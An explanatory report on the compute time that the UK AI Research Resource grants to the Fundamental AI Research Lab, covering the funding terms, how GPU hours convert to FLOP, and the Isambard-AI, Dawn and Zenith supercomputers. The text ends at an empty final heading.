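# Computing power from the AI Research Resource for the UK's Fundamental AI Research Lab

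## The lab, the AI Research Resource and how computing power is counted

On 4 March 2026 the UK government announced the Fundamental AI Research Lab, a publicly funded laboratory for basic research into how artificial intelligence (AI) systems work and how researchers might build them differently. The government would provide up to £40 million over six years, which Global Government Forum's *UK government to launch AI research lab to support ‘bold, high-risk’ innovation* (2026) converts to about US$53.4 million. The lab would also have free time on the AI Research Resource (AIRR), the country's public AI supercomputers. The UK government's press release, *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, gives only a loose value for this time, "worth tens of millions of pounds". That phrase implies at least £20 million, which is half the maximum cash funding.

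In June 2026 the one planned lab became two, SOFAIR under University College London (UCL) and BOLD under the University of Oxford, and ministers raised the total funding to as much as £60 million (UK government, *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper, more reliable*). References to a single "lab" in the March documents are therefore out of date.

The lab's purpose is to change how AI is designed. Current models hallucinate, meaning that they produce false statements in the same confident tone as true ones. Their memory is unreliable and their reasoning is hard to predict. For several years, companies have responded to such faults mainly by building bigger models of the same general kind, using more training data and more chips. The UK government wanted the lab to "rethink how AI tools are built, rather than simply scaling up existing systems". UKRI's call for applications, *Fundamental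 AI Research Lab*, likewise states that the needed advances "will not simply emerge from scaling models". It set no research priorities beyond that. Applicants had to choose areas that commercial labs leave alone because the work is too risky or at too early a stage. They also could not duplicate what is emphasised by "industrial frontier AI labs", the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

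So the government was not setting up a public competitor to those companies. A company could not apply alone, and every bid needed an organisation with the power to award degrees. But Raia Hadsell, who chaired the panel reviewing the bids, is a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and one of the government's AI ambassadors.

The £40 million was a maximum, and most of it was conditional. UKRI offered up to £6 million for the first 18 months of research and up to £1.9 million over six years to train at least ten doctoral students. Up to £32 million more would follow if the lab passed a stage gate, a review of its full plans during the first year. These sums total £39.9 million. The research money covers only 80% of the work's full cost to a university, including overheads, so the host institutions have to find the rest elsewhere.

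### Who is responsible for what

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) announced the lab, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was its public advocate. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, works through specialised councils. One of them, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), ran the competition, pays the grants and has a seat on the lab's leadership board. Until the stage gate, the winner was to meet EPSRC and DSIT at least once a month. The lab was also an early step in UKRI's wider AI strategy, worth £1.6 billion over four years.

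AIRR supplies the machines, but it pays no grants and had no part in choosing the research. EPSRC guaranteed the lab 2 million GPU hours a year on AIRR in the call. The GPU hour is explained below.

It has become harder to say which department is responsible for AIRR, because a new Prime Minister broke up DSIT in July 2026. Before that summer, DSIT and UKRI governed AIRR jointly, according to UKRI's *Turing AI Pioneer Interdisciplinary Fellowships EOI for AI Research Resource*. According to *Machinery of Government changes*, the UK government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, AI strategy and the AI Security Institute moved to the Cabinet Office, and the old business department became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST). The fact sheet does not mention AIRR.

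The indirect evidence points clearly to BIST. *All change in government departments for the tech sector*, written by Claire Penketh for BCS, the professional body for computing, reported that DSIT's science and innovation portfolio went there. In November 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reported that BIST had published the first evaluation of AIRR and a study it had commissioned on future demand for AI computing. A department does not normally publish the evaluation of another department's programme. The Cabinet Office still has some influence through Narayan, who kept the AI brief. In September the chair of the Commons science committee wrote to him as a minister in both departments (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

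### What AIRR is and why the government built it

AIRR is a small group of state-funded, university-run supercomputers with chips suited to AI. As of November 2026, the UK government's *AI Research Resource* listed two machines, Isambard-AI at Bristol and Zenith at Cambridge. Older documents name Dawn as the Cambridge machine. Its users are academics, other public researchers and small and medium-sized companies. Their projects must take place in the UK and aim to benefit it.

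The idea for the AI Research Resource (AIRR) came from the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, which a panel led by Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and Google vice president, delivered in March 2023. In AI, "compute" means the computing power used to train, test or run AI systems, but the panel used the word for all large-scale computing. Ghahramani wrote that public investment in AI compute was "seriously lagging". The panel found that in November 2022 the UK had 1.3% of the world's compute capacity and none of the 25 most powerful machines. Both figures cover all supercomputing, including climate modelling and physics, so they support the point about AI only indirectly. The panel wanted AI researchers to have more capacity immediately and proposed setting up AIRR by summer 2023.

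The government set aside £100 million for the AI Research Resource in the Spring Budget of 2023 and tripled that to £300 million at the AI Safety Summit in November, according to UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*. UKRI expected the two machines then planned to increase the UK's AI supercomputing capacity at least thirtyfold. Later accounts of the cost differ. Salmon puts the initial stage at £250 million, while the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* gives roughly £350 million for Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030, a longer period that may explain part of the difference.

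Officials have described the shortage in strong terms ever since. In its guidance on AIRR, the UK government refers to an "acute under-provision" of public compute for AI. Its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) describes public systems as "routinely oversubscribed", leading researchers to go elsewhere or settle for less ambitious projects. Narayan said much the same of researchers and start-ups in the University of Cambridge's *Government funding boost for Cambridge supercomputer*. These statements come from people making the case for their own programme. The commissioned studies that Salmon summarises give a more mixed picture. London Economics, the consultancy that evaluated AIRR, found that capacity had met demand in the early period, though signs of strain were beginning to appear. Technopolis, another consultancy, estimated that national facilities meet about 15% of the UK's demand for advanced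 compute, but supply just under a third of what academics use. Its survey probably over-represents people who already use the national machines, so the academic share may be lower. Even so, a university researcher is far more likely than a company to depend on a public supercomputer.

AIRR gives its users computing time but no cash. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in February 2026, called AIRR "free to use" for scientists, public bodies, start-ups and smaller firms (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). UKRI states that "No funding is provided" through the Gateway route, which serves newcomers and people testing an idea. UKRI applied the same rule to a call for much larger projects, describing the process as "purely for compute resource". A team that wins time on AIRR must therefore pay its researchers and programmers from some other source.

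Funders call this in-kind support, meaning a service in place of money. The Fundamental AI Research Lab was to receive both money for salaries and studentships from EPSRC and machine time from AIRR. The two are not interchangeable, because the lab cannot use unused hours to pay for another researcher, or take them to a commercial supplier if the AIRR machines are busy or unsuitable.

### GPUs, GPU hours and FLOP

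Most AI models train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips originally designed for drawing images. Brightening a photograph of a million pixels means doing the same small calculation a million times. Each calculation is independent of the others, so a GPU can do thousands at once, far more than an ordinary processor. A neural network, the type of program behind current AI, consists largely of multiplications and additions that can also run side by side.

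A GPU hour is the use of one GPU for one hour, so 100 GPUs running for ten hours use 1,000 GPU hours. The unit measures how long GPUs are occupied, not how fast they are or how well the software uses them. AIRR's partners include the chip designers AMD, Intel and Nvidia, and an hour on one machine may not produce the same amount of work as an hour on the other. Technopolis dealt with this problem in its national estimates by expressing demand in hours on one chip, Nvidia's H100.

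Researchers measure the work itself by counting floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Multiplying 1.5 by 2.5 and then adding 0.25 takes two. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses.

FLOPS, with a capital S, normally means FLOP per second, so it measures speed rather than an amount of computation. Official documents mostly use FLOPS. In its roadmap, the UK government gave AIRR's capacity in 2025 as 21 AI exaFLOPS, or 21 billion billion calculations per second. It said that a billion people with calculators, each doing one sum a second, would need about 665 years to match one second of AIRR. The "AI" in the unit refers to low-precision arithmetic, which is accurate enough for AI models and which modern chips do especially fast. Standard supercomputer rankings use more precise arithmetic, so their figures are not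 comparable with those in AI exaFLOPS.

GPU hours convert into FLOP once the speed of the chip is known:

total FLOP = number of GPUs × seconds of running time × FLOP per second for each GPU × share of that speed achieved in practice

Suppose a chip has a top speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and a training program reaches 40% of it because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. One hundred such chips running for ten hours, or 36,000 seconds, perform 100 × 36,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 1.44 × 10²¹ FLOP. A program that reached only 20% would do half as much training in the same 1,000 GPU hours.

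### Small experiments and large training runs

A lab that sets out to avoid mere scaling still needs a great deal of compute, and it needs it in two different patterns.

Most of the work is trial and error on small models. A team might have a new rule for how a network learns from its mistakes. To compare it with the standard rule, the team trains models with both. It tries several settings of each, since a good method can perform badly with the wrong settings. It also repeats every run from different random starting points to rule out luck, and uses more than one size of model. With two rules, six settings of each, five starting points and three model sizes, the team needs 180 training runs. At an average of 50 GPU hours each (an invented but modest figure), the comparison uses 9,000 GPU hours, and the most likely result is that the new rule is no better. The Gateway route suits work on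 this scale because UKRI allows each project up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months.

An idea that works in small experiments must then be tested in a large run, because results on small models do not always carry over to larger ones. An advantage may shrink as the model grows, or training may become unstable in ways that did not appear at the smaller size. One run on 500 GPUs for 30 days takes 360,000 GPU hours, forty times as many as all 180 small experiments together. That is more than Gateway allows but within the range of the call for larger projects, in which UKRI let applicants request between 200,000 and 1,000,000 GPU hours over six months.

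Small runs are independent of one another, so they can fill whatever gaps the schedule leaves. In a large run, hundreds of chips work on a single model and constantly exchange results, so they must all be free at the same time and have fast connections between them. This is why the UK government plans to keep dedicated supercomputers at the core of AIRR for training, and to buy cloud computing for work that divides more easily. What a lab can do therefore depends on how many GPUs it can use at once, as well as on its yearly total of GPU hours. With 50 GPUs over 300 days, the same 360,000 hours would be enough for a long series of small experiments, but the large run would take ten times as long.

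EPSRC asked for research that could "shape the trajectory of AI model development", but evidence from small models alone will rarely persuade the companies that build the largest ones. The size of run needed to persuade them has also grown quickly. Ghahramani's panel estimated in 2023 that the compute used for the largest machine-learning models had increased by a factor of 10 billion in ten years.

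## The terms of the two million GPU hours a year

The figure of 2 million GPU hours a year comes from UKRI's call for applications, which EPSRC opened in early March 2026 and closed on 31 March. The UK government promised "substantial in-kind access" to AIRR in its press release but gave no number of hours. The call is therefore the governing document for the computing time, although EPSRC held back some further grant conditions until it made the award.

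EPSRC stated the offer differently in three places. In the description of the lab's scope, it offered up to £40 million and "a guarantee" of 2 million GPU hours a year. It offered 3 million hours with the first research grant, which lasts 18 months. For the five-year grant that could follow, it offered "the equivalent of up to 2 million GPU hours" a year.

The first two statements agree, since 3 million hours over a year and a half is 2 million a year. The third is weaker because "up to" sets a maximum instead of guaranteeing a minimum, so an award of 500,000 hours a year would be consistent with it but would fall short of the earlier guarantee. The most natural reading is that the 3 million hours are guaranteed, while the later hours depend on the stage gate and on how much computing the lab can justify. UKRI already works this way with the Turing AI Pioneer fellows, who are researchers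 with three-year awards. It offered them "up to" 6 million hours in total, and its terms allow it to move hours from fellows who need less to those who need more.

### The money that comes with the hours

EPSRC quoted the grants at full economic cost, which is everything a project costs a university, including a share of things the university would pay for anyway. UKRI (2022) divides this cost into directly incurred, directly allocated and indirect costs. A researcher hired for the project is a directly incurred cost. The other two categories cover shared resources, which RCUK, the research councils' former umbrella body, listed as the time of permanent academic staff, the upkeep of buildings, and services such as the finance department, the library and central computing.

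EPSRC's 80% share of this total is its standard rate, according to UKRI's *Costs you can apply for*. The call uses £40 million for both the most that EPSRC would pay in total and the full economic cost of the five-year research grant, of which EPSRC's 80% is £32 million.

| Grant | Period | Full economic cost | EPSRC pays | Host institutions find | AIRR time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First research grant | May 2026 to October 2027 | up to £7.5 million | up to £6 million | up to £1.5 million | 3 million GPU hours |
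| Training grant | six years | up to £1.9 million | up to £1.9 million | nothing | none stated |
| Second research grant, after the stage gate | five years from May 2027 | up to £40 million | up to £32 million | up to £8 million | up to 2 million GPU hours a year |

At the maximum, the hosts would contribute £9.5 million of their own. The true figure could be higher, because UK universities on average recover only about 70% of the full cost of such research, according to *Understanding Low Levels of FEC Cost Recovery on UKRI grants* (Vorley, Roper and Nelles, 2025). At that rate, EPSRC's first £6 million would support work costing nearly £8.6 million, and the hosts would have to cover £2.6 million instead of £1.5 million.

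The computing time is offered separately from the cash, so the hosts do not have to supply a fifth of it. The first research grant comes with one GPU hour for every £2 from EPSRC, and the second with one for every £3.20. The lab would therefore get more computing time per pound at the start, when it would still be hiring and have the fewest people to use it. EPSRC told applicants to budget for the equivalent of at least six full-time postdoctoral researchers to support the doctoral students, but few of these researchers could have been in post on 1 May 2026.

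### The stage gate and the six-month overlap

EPSRC planned to interview applicants on 16 and 17 April 2026 and start the grants on 1 May. About six months later, the lab would submit a detailed application for the second research grant. A panel of experts would interview its leaders, and EPSRC aimed to announce the result by the start of February 2027, three months before the new grant was due to begin. When UKRI announced two labs in June, it scheduled their assessment for autumn 2026. At an even rate, the lab would have used about 1 million GPU hours by the time it applied. That is enough for many small experiments, but six months leaves little time to plan a large training run, complete it and analyse the results.

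The two research grants overlap. The first runs until the end of October 2027 and the second starts on 1 May 2027, so for six months the lab would hold both. This affects the total number of hours:

- at 2 million hours a year for six years, the total is 12 million;
- if the lab receives 3 million hours with the first grant and the full 2 million a year for five years with the second, the total is 13 million.

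The difference is the 1 million hours in the overlap. EPSRC did not say whether they count once or twice. Counting them once fits its headline offer of 2 million a year, so 12 million is the safer figure.

A lab that failed the stage gate would keep its first grant, and presumably its 3 million hours, until October 2027. Its doctoral students would still have funding after that, since it lasts four years and some could start as late as the 2027 to 2028 academic year, but EPSRC attached the hours to the research grant, not the training grant. EPSRC asked applicants to show that they could support the students whether or not they won the second grant. For computing, that would mean using a university's own machines or applying to AIRR again through one of its other routes.

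### What the government can interrupt

All use of AIRR under the grant is subject to "scheduling prioritisation", meaning that the government can put other work first. EPSRC gave two examples of such work, "responding to national crises" and "enabling large-scale research for public benefit". The first is a narrow exception, but the second could cover much of what AIRR exists to do, including the lab's own research.

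When this disrupts the lab's plans, the lab is to receive advance notice and help to reschedule promptly. EPSRC set no minimum notice period and no limit on the length of an interruption, and it offered no extra hours as compensation. The guarantee covers the number of hours but not when the lab can use them, which could matter a good deal before a deadline such as the stage gate.

These terms are standard for AIRR. The Turing fellows accepted an almost identical clause. The *AI open access call*, which offered up to 1.4 million GPU hours per project in 2026, lets UKRI and BIST pause a project's access for "high priority projects and urgent national requirements". The lab has a larger allocation than these users, but nothing in the call gives it priority over them.

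An interruption should delay the lab without erasing its finished work, at least on Isambard-AI, the Bristol machine. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS), which runs the machine, limits each job to 24 hours, according to BriCS's *Job scheduling*. A longer training run has to save its progress in files called checkpoints and continue from the latest one in a new job. A month-long run therefore takes at least 30 successive jobs, and after a pause the team can resume from the last checkpoint.

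### Planning the hours, and the ban on large equipment

Applicants' "Vision and Approach" document, one of the two primary criteria for assessment, had to include a plan for using the AIRR time. The document was limited to four pages, plus a page for a diagram of the work, and also had to cover the research agenda, the first 18 months of delivery, recruitment and risks. Applicants had less than four weeks to write it. Within those limits, they could describe the general pattern of use, but hardly a schedule of experiments.

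EPSRC also barred the lab from using the first grant to buy any item of equipment worth more than £25,000, including VAT. That is enough for staff workstations but not for a cluster of GPUs. The lab could not, for example, spend £1 million of its £6 million on its own machines as a backup for interruptions on AIRR. EPSRC did not forbid renting cloud computers, but doing so would leave less money for salaries.

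The lab could not rely on outside partners for computing power at the start either, because EPSRC did not allow applicants to name project partners in the initial bid and expected them only at the stage gate. EPSRC wanted the lab to attract "substantial match funding and resource" from industry and others over the six years, and it invited host universities to describe any facilities or equipment they would provide. A lab without a well-equipped host would therefore depend almost entirely on AIRR for large experiments in the first 18 months. The equipment ban applies to the initial grant, and EPSRC had not published the rules for the second.

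### 228 GPUs, or 4.2% of Isambard-AI

A year has 365 × 24 = 8,760 hours. Dividing the annual allocation by that number gives the number of GPUs it would keep busy all year:

2,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 228 GPUs

According to BriCS's *System Specifications*, Isambard-AI has 168 GPUs in its first phase and 5,280 in its second, or 5,448 altogether. If none of them ever stopped, they would supply:

5,448 × 8,760 ≈ 47.7 million GPU hours a year

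The lab's 2 million hours are about 4.2% of that. Public computing centres calculate capacity in the same way. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026) puts the capacity of the French supercomputer Jean Zay at "up to 12.75 million" GPU hours a year, which is what its 1,456 newest GPUs would supply if they ran all year without a break. No real machine does this, and if maintenance and faults took up a tenth of the year on Isambard-AI, the lab's share of the remaining hours would rise to about 4.7%. Its share of AIRR as a whole is smaller, because AIRR also includes the Cambridge machine.

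The 228 GPUs are an average, not a block reserved for the lab. BriCS's *How Isambard works* explains that every job on Isambard-AI waits in a shared queue until enough GPUs are free. The lab might have 20 GPUs on some days and 1,000 on others. In principle, it could use its whole year's allocation in just over 15 days by running on all of Isambard-AI.

BriCS expects projects to spread their hours evenly, and its *Resource Management Model* describes using a year's allocation in a single month as unfair to other users. Large training runs do not fit this policy well. The earlier example of 500 GPUs for 30 days would take 18% of the lab's annual hours in one month, more than twice the even rate. BriCS allows any technically sound request within a project's allocation and the queue limits, so the policy probably leaves room for such a run, but the lab would have to use fewer hours in other months.

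The lab could lose hours that it saves for later. Under BriCS's *Accounting*, a project can carry unused time from month to month but loses whatever is left when the project ends. Some allocations also have a minimum use per month or quarter, and a project that uses less forfeits the difference. EPSRC did not say whether the lab's allocation would have a minimum. If it doesn't, the lab need not lose any hours to the slow first months of hiring, as long as it catches up before October 2027.

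An hour charged also does not always correspond to an hour of useful work on a GPU. Each Isambard-AI node has four GPUs, and BriCS counts usage in node hours, so 2 million GPU hours would appear as 500,000 node hours. BriCS charges for whichever part of the node a job uses most. If a job runs on two GPUs but occupies all the node's CPUs, BriCS charges it for four GPUs. BriCS also adds a 50% surcharge for a small pool of nodes set aside for debugging and other short interactive work.

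### Converting the hours into FLOP

Isambard-AI uses the GH200 chip, and NVIDIA's datasheet gives its top speed as 990 teraFLOPS, or about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training. The datasheet also gives a figure twice as high, but only for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the numbers because they are zero, so that figure does not apply to ordinary training.

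The conversion then takes three steps:

1. 2,000,000 GPU hours × 3,600 seconds = 7.2 × 10⁹ GPU seconds
2. 7.2 × 10⁹ × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second ≈ 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at top speed
3. 7.1 × 10²⁴ × 0.4 ≈ 2.85 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation

The utilisation in the last step, the share of top speed achieved in practice, is the least certain number in the calculation. The assumed 40% is about what a large company achieves. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43% for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained on clusters of H100s, the type of GPU inside the GH200. A university lab may not do as well on a shared public machine.

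The best evidence comes from Apertus, a language model that Swiss public institutions trained on Alps, a supercomputer with the same GH200 chips and the same power limit of 660 watts each. *Apertus* (2025) puts the training of its largest version, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), at 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million GPU hours, which implies a utilisation of about 31.5%. The lab's annual hours are a third of that total, so at the same efficiency they would yield 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This conversion needs no assumption about the chip's top speed.

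Even that utilisation is somewhat overstated, because the 6 million hours leave out failures, downtime and early performance problems. The Apertus team estimated that a realistic repeat of the run, with overheads, would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs, which is 8.8 million GPU hours and a utilisation of 21%. Jobs on Isambard-AI use up a project's allocation for as long as they occupy the GPUs, including much of the time they spend restarting or waiting, so the 21% figure is more relevant for budgeting.

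Results elsewhere vary widely. The training runs in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) were much smaller, at about 15,600 GPU hours for end-to-end training, and averaged 56% on H100s. At the other end, *EngGPT2* (2026) reports an average of 21% on older chips during the main stage of training, and well below 10% in the later stages that adapt a model for use. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives 21% for steady running on much newer chips, and 18% once the slow periods after restarts are included. Applied to the lab's 2 million hours on GH200s, these rates give:

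| Utilisation | FLOP in a year | Where a training run achieved it |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 1.28 × 10²⁴ | *Beam Model Technical Report*, including restarts |
| 21% | 1.50 × 10²⁴ | *EngGPT2*, main stage; also the *Apertus* estimate with overheads |
| 31.5% | 2.25 × 10²⁴ | *Apertus*, main run |
| 40% | 2.85 × 10²⁴ | Llama 3.1, approximately |
| 56% | 3.99 × 10²⁴ | *Deep Ignorance* |

The highest result is about three times the lowest for the same number of GPU hours. A result of 2.85 × 10²⁴ is attainable, but a new team doing large runs seems more likely to get between 1.5 and 2.25 × 10²⁴.

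The lab's remit may push it towards the lower end. Engineers have spent years tuning software for standard AI model designs, and an unfamiliar design does not get the full benefit of that work. Apertus departed from the standard in a fairly small way, by using a new activation function, one of the simple formulas that a network applies between its larger calculations. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the new function stopped the program from running with some versions of the software, and that the supercomputing centre's engineers had to write special GPU code for it. They also traced slowdowns and crashes to the network, the storage system and the chips' driver software. A lab that sets out to redesign AI models will need to pay people with these skills from its grant.

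Changing two other assumptions could raise the total. The GH200 runs twice as fast in FP8, an 8-bit format, though the lower precision does not suit every calculation. The chips will also change, and EPSRC promised GPU hours up to 2032 without naming one. The B300 used for Beam has a top speed of 2,250 teraFLOPS in BF16, nearly 2.3 times that of the GH200, so if AIRR moved to chips of that kind, the same 2 million hours could yield more than twice as many FLOP. But the call does not define EPSRC's phrase "the equivalent of", which might allow EPSRC to count an hour on a faster chip as more than one hour, in which case the lab would gain little from the upgrade.

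## Isambard-AI, Dawn and Zenith, the supercomputers that supply it

EPSRC offered the lab 2 million GPU hours a year through AIRR, but UKRI's call does not name a machine. AIRR's machines have chips from different manufacturers, so the choice of machine affects how much computing the lab gets from each hour and how much work its software needs.

When the call opened, AIRR consisted of Isambard-AI at Bristol and Dawn at Cambridge, and the UK government still described it that way in June 2026. On 15 October UKRI withdrew Dawn from the Gateway route and added Zenith, a newer Cambridge machine. UKRI's notice for that route, *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, now lists Isambard-AI and Zenith as AIRR's clusters.

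Most, and perhaps all, of the lab's hours are likely to come from Isambard-AI, mainly because it is much bigger than Dawn or Zenith. The guaranteed hours are about 4% of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year. They would have taken 22% of Dawn's yearly maximum, and would take about 40% of Zenith's if Zenith has the 576 GPUs that its benchmark entry implies (the calculation is below).

UKRI also directs other large projects to Isambard-AI in Bristol. Its *AIRR compute opportunity*, the notice for the open access call, offers time only on that machine. The University of Cambridge limited each Dawn user to 64 GPUs at a time, according to its *Running jobs on DAWN*. At that limit, a training run of 360,000 GPU hours would take 234 days, compared with 30 days on 500 GPUs.

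UKRI could still divide the hours between the two sites. According to the University of Cambridge's *Dawn*, projects approved by UKRI go to Cambridge or Bristol depending on "suitability and availability". The lab might run small experiments at Cambridge and large ones at Bristol, but it would have to maintain its code for two kinds of chip.

### Isambard-AI at Bristol

The government paid £225 million for Isambard-AI, according to The Next Web's *Britain just launched its top supercomputer. Here’s how it ranks globally* (2025). It confirmed the funding in late 2023, and the machine opened in July 2025. A system of this size usually takes three to five years, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Bristol saved time by housing the machine in what looks like four large shipping containers joined together instead of constructing a conventional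 building. Early users had the small first phase from late 2024.

Each of the 5,448 chips is an Nvidia GH200, which Nvidia calls a "superchip" because it combines two processors. One is a Grace CPU, a general-purpose processor with 72 cores, which prepares the data and runs the parts of a program that do not suit a GPU. The other is an H100 GPU, which does most of the arithmetic. The link between them is much faster than in most servers, where the CPU and GPU are separate components, and the GPU can use the CPU's memory when its own is full. The GPU has 96 GB of memory and the CPU has 120 GB. Four superchips make up a node, the basic unit of the machine, and the University of Bristol's *Lifting the lid on Isambard-AI, the UK’s fastest AI supercomputer* gives the combined memory of a node as 864 GB.

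A network called Slingshot 11 connects the 1,362 nodes. Each node has four links, one for each GPU, and each link carries 200 gigabits, or 25 gigabytes, per second (BriCS). In a large training run, the links mostly carry corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, one set of corrections in 16-bit numbers is 14 GB, which one link can send in just over half a second. A run may need hundreds of thousands of these exchanges. Programmers avoid much of the delay by sending one part of the corrections while the GPUs are still calculating the next, but a slow network would still leave GPUs idle.

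Isambard-AI uses about 5 megawatts, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA unveils UKs fastest and one of the worlds most efficient supercomputers*. BriCS caps each superchip at 660 watts, so the chips account for up to 3.6 megawatts of that. Pipes carry coolant through the hardware, and the University of Bristol estimates that cooling adds only 6% to the electricity the computer uses. If Isambard-AI draws 5 megawatts at full load, each GPU hour uses about 0.9 kilowatt-hours, and the lab's annual allocation would use about 1.8 million kilowatt-hours.

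### Two very different speeds for the same machine

Isambard-AI has a measured speed of 216.5 petaFLOPS, or 216.5 million billion operations per second, according to TOP500, the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. It ranked 11th in both 2025 lists.

The ranking depends on Linpack, a test that solves a huge set of equations in the high-precision 64-bit arithmetic that scientific simulation needs. Lockwood calculates in *Isambard AI* that the run used 1,260 of the nodes, lasted 58 minutes and reached 43 teraFLOPS per GPU.

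The government's figure of 21 AI exaFLOPS is nearly a hundred times higher. STFC's *Isambard-AI* (2023), a set of slides on the design, specifies that this is for 8-bit arithmetic. The figure also appears to assume sparse calculations. The arithmetic works out as follows:

- 5,448 GPUs at 990 teraFLOPS, the ordinary 16-bit speed, make 5.4 exaFLOPS;
- 8-bit numbers double that to 10.8;
- sparse calculation doubles it again to 21.6.

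Most training would therefore have about a quarter of the advertised speed available to it, even before the usual losses.

### How a project gets its hours and runs its jobs

BriCS operates Isambard-AI, but UKRI and the sponsoring department award time on it. An online portal records the hours against a named project, and the principal investigator, the researcher in charge, then invites the other members. A team that runs short of hours has to ask the body that awarded them, because BriCS cannot add time or extend a project.

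UKRI requires each Turing AI Pioneer fellow to obtain 10,000 GPU hours through the Gateway route before starting, to learn the system, do test runs and fix technical problems. EPSRC did not require this of the lab, but a new team could well use that much of its main allocation for the same tasks.

A program called Slurm decides when each job runs. The researcher submits a short script that gives the number of GPUs, the maximum running time and the program to start. While a large job waits for hundreds of GPUs, Slurm can use the ones already free to run short jobs that will finish before the large job is due to start. BriCS gives this as one reason for its 24-hour limit on jobs, since very long jobs would leave fewer gaps for short ones.

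On the main part of Isambard-AI, each user can have up to 256 jobs running and up to 512 running or waiting. Slurm rejects any jobs beyond 512. These limits are generous for small experiments. A researcher using one GPU per run could have all 180 runs in the earlier example going at once. Each 50-hour run would need three successive jobs to stay within the 24-hour limit, and the whole comparison could finish in a little over two days if the GPUs were free.

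The limits apply per person, not per project, so a lab with 20 researchers could have thousands of jobs running. BriCS sets no maximum number of GPUs per job on this part of the machine. The first phase has a maximum of 32 GPUs per project.

### Dawn and its replacement at Cambridge

Dawn was AIRR's first machine. The government announced it with Isambard-AI at the AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and for a time it was the most powerful AI supercomputer in the UK, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Rise of Dawn*. It has 256 Dell servers, each with four Intel Data Center GPU Max 1550 chips, or 1,024 GPUs in total. Early users started in January 2024. By March 2025, Dawn had 140 users on 65 projects, according to slides by the director of Cambridge's research computing service (Calleja, 2025).

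Dawn's benchmark result was weak for its size. TOP500's *Dawn* lists a measured speed of 19.46 petaFLOPS, only 36% of the theoretical maximum, while Isambard-AI reached 78% of its own. Cambridge had little time to tune Dawn, since the TOP500 result came three weeks after delivery, according to Calleja's slides. Dawn fell from 40th place on the TOP500 list in November 2023 to 92nd two years later.

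Zenith received its funding in early 2026. insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026) reported £36 million for a system that would use AMD's MI355X GPUs and make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful. DSIT provided £16 million of this and UKRI £20 million, according to Varsity's *Gov grants £36m to Cambridge supercomputer*. The university launched Zenith in June 2026 without disclosing the number of GPUs.

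The number can be worked out from the TOP500 entry of June 2026, which ranked Zenith 68th with a measured 34.77 petaFLOPS and gave it 156,672 "cores". TOP500 counts the cores of the CPUs together with the compute units of the GPUs. According to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, a node has two CPUs with 64 cores each and eight GPUs. An MI355X has 256 compute units, so:

- cores in one node: (2 × 64) + (8 × 256) = 2,176
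- nodes: 156,672 ÷ 2,176 = 72
- GPUs: 72 × 8 = 576

The division leaves no remainder, which is good evidence that the method is right. But 576 is a minimum, because a benchmark run can leave out part of a machine, as Isambard-AI's did. Sunrise, a fusion research machine at Culham that launched alongside Zenith, has the same core count and speed in its TOP500 entry, so the two machines are probably identical.

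The claimed sixfold increase is hard to reproduce with Zenith's 576 GPUs. Zenith's measured speed is only 1.8 times Dawn's, and the ratio is about 1.7 in 16-bit arithmetic, using the peak speeds below. Matching six Dawns in 16-bit would take roughly 2,000 MI355Xs, and £36 million would leave less than £18,000 for each, including its share of the servers, network and storage. The claim more likely compares the two machines at different precisions. The MI355X is four times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit, which would make Zenith in 4-bit nearly seven times as fast as Dawn in 16-bit, but few researchers would get a sixfold gain in training.

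### Whether Dawn still runs

Sources differ on whether Zenith has replaced Dawn. In coverage of the launch, National Technology News' *University of Cambridge launches new supercomputer initiative with AMD and Dell* called Zenith "the upgraded version" of Dawn, and HTN, a health technology news site, reported that it replaces Dawn, which had supported more than 350 projects. But the University of Cambridge's *UK Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* still listed both machines as part of AIRR in July.

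Zenith is a separate machine from Dawn, with different CPUs and GPUs, so Cambridge could run both. In August the first Zenith users logged in through Dawn's login nodes, following an early version of the University of Cambridge guide. By November Zenith had its own login nodes, but the guide still referred to logging in to Dawn.

Dawn has probably left AIRR, but Cambridge may still be running it. New Gateway projects have been unable to request it since 15 October. UKRI's notice has no instructions for projects that already had hours on Dawn, and some may have continued there. Whether Dawn is still running hardly matters for the Fundamental AI Research Lab, since Dawn is no longer on offer and most of the lab's work was still to come.

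Zenith entered early access in August 2026 and became available through Gateway in October, but Cambridge's guide gives no date for full service. The site has had problems with power and cooling. The University of Cambridge's *West Cambridge Data Centre Upgrade and Planned Disruption June 2025* records a cooling failure in August 2025 that took two weeks to resolve. It also provisionally schedules a shutdown of up to eight days from 8 December 2026. The notice does not list Zenith, which opened after the last update, but Zenith relies on storage that would be offline.

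### Zenith's second purpose

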